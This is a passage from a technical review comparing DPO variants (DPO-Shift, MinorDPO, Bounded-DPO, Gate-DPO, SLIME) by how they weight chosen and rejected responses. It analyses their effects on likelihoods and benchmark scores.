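with f between 0.5 and 1. Flex-DPO, which Yan and colleagues proposed, has the same form, with separate coefficients β⁺ and β⁻ for the chosen and rejected responses, so f is β⁻/β⁺.

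In both methods, d_l/d_w equals f, but the loss itself changes as well. Unlike the DPO loss, the new one is lower if both log-probabilities rise by the same amount, so the three pathways to a margin of 15 have different losses when f = 0.5 and β = 0.1:

| Pathway | Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | Loss with f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | +20 | +5 | 0.201 | 0.160 |
| They part | +5 | −10 | 0.201 | 0.313 |
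| Both fall | −5 | −20 | 0.201 | 0.474 |

Suppression still does not stop on its own, and a smaller f does not always weaken it. In the last row, d_l is 0.019 with f = 0.5 and 0.018 with DPO, while d_w has doubled to 0.038. The lower coefficient delays saturation, which cancels the reduction in d_l. Yan and colleagues recommend a small β⁻ to slow the fall of the rejected response, but this works only while that response's probability is still fairly close to its reference value.

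Yang and colleagues prove that one DPO-Shift step raises the chosen log-probability more than one DPO step does, with a difference proportional to (1 − f) s_w·s_l. Their formula ignores the change in saturation, so it is exact only to first order at the start of training. With a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, the dot product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. For most of the rest, a smaller rejected weight reduces the initial gain in the chosen response. The dot product was smaller than ‖s_l‖² in 81.7% of pairs. In nearly all the others, the equations imply that a DPO step would at first make even the rejected response more likely.

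Small changes in f had large effects on the probability of chosen responses. With f = 0.95, the average probability per token of chosen test responses was about 0.22, compared with 0.05 after DPO. (Yang and colleagues report perplexities of 4.5 and 19.0, which are the inverses of these averages.) The share of pairs ranked correctly hardly changed. This sensitivity to f is consistent with the equations if the score vectors are nearly parallel. For example, if the chosen and rejected vectors have lengths of 1 and 1.1 and the cosine between them is 0.95, the chosen log-probability changes by −0.045 under DPO and by +0.007 with f = 0.95.

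In the opposite direction, a model trained with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text. When f is above 1, making both responses less likely together lowers the loss, so the loss directly rewards displacement.

The quality of the answers depended less clearly on f. These are MT-Bench scores after training on UltraFeedback:

| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
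| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

For Llama, f values from 0.8 to 0.9 beat DPO by 0.1 to 0.2 points. For Qwen, no fixed value beat DPO, but a schedule that raised f from 0.95 to 1 during training reached 7.04. Both models scored well below DPO at f = 0.5, even though a smaller f made the chosen responses more likely. Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift wins direct comparisons with DPO when f is close to 1. But the judge in that test had to reward closeness to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that makes such answers more likely.

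Yan and colleagues found a similar optimum in Chinese poetry, where fixed rules check features such as the number of lines, the rhyme and the tone pattern. With β⁺ at 0.1, scores improved as they lowered β⁻ to about 0.08 and got worse below that. They suspect that a very small β⁻ makes DPO behave much like SFT on the chosen responses, which generalises less well. In mathematics, a β⁻ of 0.01 still outperformed DPO, so the best ratio depends heavily on the task.

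### Which explanation do the gains support?

The methods are easier to compare on a single example. Take two 100-token responses that both started at a log-probability of −50 and have fallen to −55 and −70, with β = 0.1 and score vectors of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6. With d_w set to 1, one step has these effects:

| Method | d_l/d_w | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | −0.20 | −2.80 |
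| AdaDPO, per token | 0.86 | −0.03 | −2.24 |
| DPO-Shift or Flex-DPO, f = 0.8 | 0.80 | +0.04 | −2.00 |
| Balanced-DPO | 0.79 | +0.06 | −1.94 |
| Reward calibration | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| SGDPO's pilot term, 60% of tokens | 0.47 | +0.44 | −0.66 |
| AdaDPO, exact and without a cap | 0.0000003 | +1.00 | +1.20 |

Only the weighting in the last row balances the derivatives for x₁ and x₂. It amounts to SFT on the chosen response, and in this example it makes the rejected response more likely and shrinks the margin. The methods that worked in practice all leave the probability derivatives extremely unequal, so we can't conclude from their success that this inequality was the problem.

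Giving chosen responses extra weight accounts for most of the gains in answer quality, and a fixed constant is sometimes enough. This doesn't explain why too much extra weight hurts, or why CPO needed less of it to separate the chosen and rejected responses. The score vectors explain both limits on the ratio of the two weights. Reward calibration, which follows from the score vectors, changed the likelihoods largely as predicted.

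But they don't predict which model will write the best answers. SGDPO's best score came with comparatively low likelihoods, and Yan and colleagues' best mathematics models had become less likely to produce the chosen responses. These experiments also don't compare reward calibration with a fixed ratio of the same average size, so they don't show whether measuring the score vectors works better than giving chosen responses a little more weight.

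## What happens when already unlikely rejected responses are pushed less?

A constant factor like the one in DPO-Shift weakens the push against every rejected response, including those the model is still likely to write. Several other methods weaken it only for responses that are already unlikely. Their designers want to stop the margin from growing through suppression alone, which the DPO loss rewards without limit.

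The simplest of these methods dates from August 2024. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, had trained models with values of β from 0.02 to 0.2 and were surprised that both responses became less likely in these runs. Their MinorDPO loss is

L = −log σ(β log x₁ − β max(0, log x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are again the chosen and rejected probabilities divided by their reference values. If the rejected response is less likely than it was under the reference model, log x₂ is negative, the second term is zero, and so is d_l. The loss pushes against the rejected response only if that response has become more likely since the start. Overlap between the two responses can cause this. In the earlier example, with score vectors of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, a step on the chosen response alone raises the rejected log-probability by 1.2. The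 penalty then switches on and pushes it back down.

Most of the margin therefore has to come from the chosen response. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, chosen responses became more likely than under the reference model. They warn that MinorDPO may under-fit, because it never pushes a bad response below its starting probability, even if the model already writes that response often.

### Bounded-DPO

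Bounded-DPO, the method from *Rethinking DPO*, makes the transition gradual. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

π_mix(y_l | x) = λπ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l | x), with λ between 0 and 1.

In terms of x₁ and x₂, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log x₁ − β log(λx₂ + 1 − λ)).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with λ = 0 the rejected response drops out. For λ = 0.5, the second logarithm can't fall below log 0.5, or −0.69, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. With β = 0.1, suppression alone can therefore lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659. Here are both losses for the earlier pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1:

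| π(y_w) | π(y_l) | DPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| 0.40 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0125 | 0.659 |
| 0.004 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0198 | 0.908 |

In the last row, where both responses have become less likely, the Bounded-DPO loss ends above its starting value.

*Rethinking DPO* proves two results for a dataset with a single pair. The first is that the loss is lowest when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. This rules out the DPO solutions that leave the chosen response unlikely, but it also means that the minimum is far from the reference model. The second result is a floor on the chosen probability throughout training:

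π(y_w | x) ≥ (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w | x)

The floor exists because the loss never exceeds its starting value of log 2, so x₁ ≥ λx₂ + 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, a drop of 0.69 in log-probability.

The proof assumes that training starts from the reference model and that the loss falls at every step. With more than one pair, only the average loss has to fall. If one pair's loss drops to 0.50, another's can rise to 0.886 without changing the average, and its chosen response can then be about 70 times less likely than at the start. The theorem explains what the loss favours, but it doesn't rule out large drops in probability for some chosen responses in a real dataset.

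### What the mixture does to the update

The rejected weight follows from the chain rule. A small change in log π(y_l | x) changes π_mix(y_l | x) by λπ(y_l | x) times as much, so the derivative of log π_mix is λπ(y_l | x) / π_mix(y_l | x), and

d_l = d_w · λπ(y_l | x) / π_mix(y_l | x).

*Rethinking DPO* instead credits the method's stability to the derivative for the rejected probability, where λ/π_mix(y_l | x), which has an upper bound, replaces DPO's 1/π(y_l | x). But 1/π(y_l | x) cancels in DPO's parameter update, as shown earlier. With λ = 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.1, the factors are:

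| π(y_l) | 1/π, DPO | λ/π_mix, Bounded-DPO | Factor on s_l, DPO | Factor on s_l, Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1 | 0.01 |

As the rejected response becomes less likely, the third column nearly doubles, while the last column shrinks by a factor of 50. Only the last column describes the push on the model's parameters, which both losses also multiply by a saturation weight. The bound in the third column can be large even for ordinary responses. If the reference log-probability is −50, λ/π_mix can reach about 5 × 10²¹.

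The shrinking factor can stop suppression when the score vectors overlap. For the pair with vectors of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, d_l/d_w starts at 0.5, inside the band where the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. As the rejected response's probability falls, the ratio drops towards the band's lower limit of 0.30, where x₂ is 0.43. If the score vectors stayed fixed, the rejected response would settle there, at 43% of its reference probability, because the chosen half of the update would raise it again if it fell further.

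### Does Bounded-DPO give better answers?

In the 100-epoch run on 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, while Bounded-DPO raised those of chosen responses and lowered those of rejected ones. The Bounded-DPO model's KL divergence from the reference model was 177, clearly lower than DPO's 372 but still large. When asked to solve x² + 3 = 12, the DPO model kept repeating an equation. The Bounded-DPO model reached the right answers, 3 and −3, but wrote a false equation on the way.

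For the main comparison, the researchers trained on the full dataset and tested the models on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The total score is the average of four accuracy measures.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | – |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 |

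Bounded-DPO scored highest at both model sizes, beating DPO by 1.9 and 1.6 points. It also beat DPO at every value of λ tested with the smaller model. But each configuration had only one run, and the sampling error of a prompt-level score is nearly 2 points. The researchers also reported the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs for each method.

On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 29.95% with Bounded-DPO and 27.45% with DPO. This single-run gain of 2.5 points is weak evidence of an improvement, because scores vary by chance between runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO five times, and the GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. The paper's two strongest variants gained about 4 points over DPO, and even those gains were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

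### Gate-DPO

Gate-DPO, the method from *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weakens the push according to how likely the rejected response is now, not how far it has fallen since the reference model. It measures this in one of two ways. The sequence statistic is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The token statistic is their 10th percentile, which can reveal a few very unlikely tokens that the mean hides. Either statistic, s, determines a single gate for the whole response:

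g = σ(α(s − τ))

L = −log σ(β log x₁ − βg log x₂)

The threshold τ is 0.10 for the sequence statistic and 0.005 for the token statistic. α, which sets how sharply the gate closes, is 50. A stop-gradient keeps the gate out of the derivative, so d_l/d_w is g. As s approaches zero, g falls only to σ(−ατ), which is 0.7% for the sequence gate but 43.8% for the token gate.

Gate-DPO and Bounded-DPO act on very different ranges. The table shows d_l/d_w for a 100-token rejected response that starts at a log-probability of −50:

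| Rejected log-probability | Mean token probability | Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | Gate-DPO, sequence gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −55 | 0.58 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| −70 | 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 |
| −230 | 0.10 | practically 0 | 0.50 |
| −300 | 0.05 | practically 0 | 0.08 |

Bounded-DPO nearly stops pushing the rejected response down after its mean token probability changes by 0.03, because the mixture uses the probability of the whole response. From then on, training resembles SFT on the chosen response with a weight that gradually saturates. The sequence gate does not affect this rejected response until its log-probability has fallen by well over 100. Still, the gate was active for about 40% of examples in the Pythia-410M experiments, presumably because many responses had low token probabilities from the start.

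The gate affects the chosen response in two ways. It reduces the drag from the rejected half of the update, which is likely to be strongest when unlikely tokens make s_l long. It also keeps d_w from fading so quickly, because a fall in the rejected log-probability now adds less to the margin inside the loss. Suppose the chosen log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 20, with β = 0.1:

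| Gate | Margin inside the loss | d_w | d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 15 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | −3 | 0.057 | 0.006 |

A gate of 0.5 has the same effect here as f = 0.5 in DPO-Shift. Only a much lower gate also weakens the push against the rejected response.

Measurements support this second effect. During the first 4,500 training examples on Anthropic-HH, the average saturation weight for Pythia-410M fell by about 25% with either gate, compared with 43.5% under DPO. The gates slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where DPO caused little saturation.

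### What gating changed

These are the changes in average log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. Cal-DPO, included for comparison, adds terms to the DPO loss that pull the two implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
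| Gate-DPO, sequence | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token | 8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

With either gate, the chosen responses gained probability, unrelated text lost far less than under DPO, and the margin was about 40% smaller. In the appendix figures from *Gradient-Gated DPO*, DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by only 4.84, and the sequence gate again turned the fall into a rise, this time of 3.50. The chosen responses also gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with the same thresholds throughout.

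It is less clear that the gate has to depend on probability. The average gate during training was roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for both versions, even though one can fall almost to zero and the other can't fall below 0.438. A run with a constant weight of about 0.65 would have shown whether it matters which pairs get the weaker push. The comparison does include DPO-Shift, which lowered the chosen log-probability by 10.60, but its schedule changed during training. Cal-DPO came close to the gated results without any gate.

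Too much gating can also stop training from making rejected responses less likely. With the token gate, rejected responses became slightly more likely under LLaMA-7B (+0.08), and after extra SFT the rise was 2.17. *Gradient-Gated DPO* attributes this to the part of the update that promotes the chosen response, which raises both responses when their gradients overlap and the gate has weakened the push against the rejected one. Here d_l/d_w has dropped below the lower limit of the band described earlier.

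### A floor for single tokens

SLIME, a method without a reference model, goes further and pushes very unlikely rejected tokens back up. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine three terms: a likelihood term for the chosen response, a margin term, and a penalty on each token of the rejected response. For a token with probability p, the penalty is

0.1 · softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5, where softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u).

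Softplus is a smooth version of max(0, u), so the penalty is small for likely tokens and grows quickly once p drops below e^(−1.25), or about 0.29. The margin term compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token and stops contributing to the loss when the gap reaches 1.5.

With the published settings, when the responses have equal averages, the margin term pushes each rejected token's log-probability down with a force of about 1.2. The penalty pushes it up with a force of 0.3 at a probability of 0.1 and 1.5 at 0.01, so the upward force is stronger below a probability of about 0.016. Once the margin term has switched off, nothing in the loss directly pushes the rejected response's probability down, and the penalty can only raise it.

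Afanasyev and Iov trained Gemma3-4B with and without the penalty. Removing it lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.74 and the Arena-Hard score from 13.1 to 12.1, though each Arena-Hard score has a margin of error of about 1. Removing the likelihood term for the chosen response lowered the scores more, to 5.21 and 11.1. The penalty's contribution is doubtful because the results depend so much on its exponent. With an exponent of 3 instead of 2.5, MT-Bench fell to 5.66, slightly below the score without any penalty. Afanasyev and Iov also report no log-probabilities, so their experiments don't show whether rejected tokens stayed above a floor.

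### Weaker rejection or less collateral loss?

A smaller margin can mean that the model has learned less about which responses to avoid, or that training suppressed other text less. The margin alone is not enough to tell which happened. IPO and the sequence gate both reached a margin of 8.48, but unrelated text lost 7.82 under IPO and only 1.42 with the gate.

Comparing the rejected responses with unrelated text better indicates how selective the suppression was. Under DPO, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by 1.2 less than that of unrelated text. With the sequence gate, it fell by 5.9 more than that of unrelated text, and with the token gate by 3.7 more. By this measure, suppression was more selective in the gated models than in the DPO model, despite their smaller margins. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs would also help, since it depends on the order of the two responses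 and not on the size of the gap.

None of these measurements shows whether the model writes better answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a pilot test on 30 UltraFeedback prompts, in which the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with their ungated versions. With so few prompts, the standard error is about 9 points. The judge picked whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer, and it sometimes chose a repetitive answer over a fluent one that was off topic.

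Better-looking likelihoods can accompany worse answers. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment. Cal-DPO, whose likelihoods resembled Gate-DPO's in the Pythia experiments, scored only 4.56 and 7.45, and DPO with an added likelihood term for the chosen response scored 4.25 and 8.45. These results show that protecting the chosen response can make alignment worse overall, although neither method directly weakens the push against the rejected response.

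Nor does a stable chosen likelihood rule out damage elsewhere. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a length-normalised DPO loss and a likelihood term for the chosen response. Chosen responses stayed at about their reference likelihood, and suppression of rejected ones supplied more than 96% of the margin. The model then did three tasks on company filings, with these average changes over eight runs:

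| Task | Accuracy, percentage points | Log-probability of the correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call in JSON | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Choosing one of five labels | −30 | −1.47 |

The log-probabilities of correct answers ranked the tasks correctly, unlike the margin and the chosen likelihood on the training pairs. The answers still need to be tested, though, because the second and third tasks had similar falls in log-probability but very different losses in accuracy. Scoring also needs care. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task seemed to drop to 62% because the model had begun writing section names in a different form. Once the scorer accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%.

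Yuan doesn't attribute the drop in accuracy to suppression, because the experiment had no run without the likelihood term. The experiment also didn't vary the rejected weight, so it can't show whether a gate or a bounded loss would have prevented the drop in accuracy.
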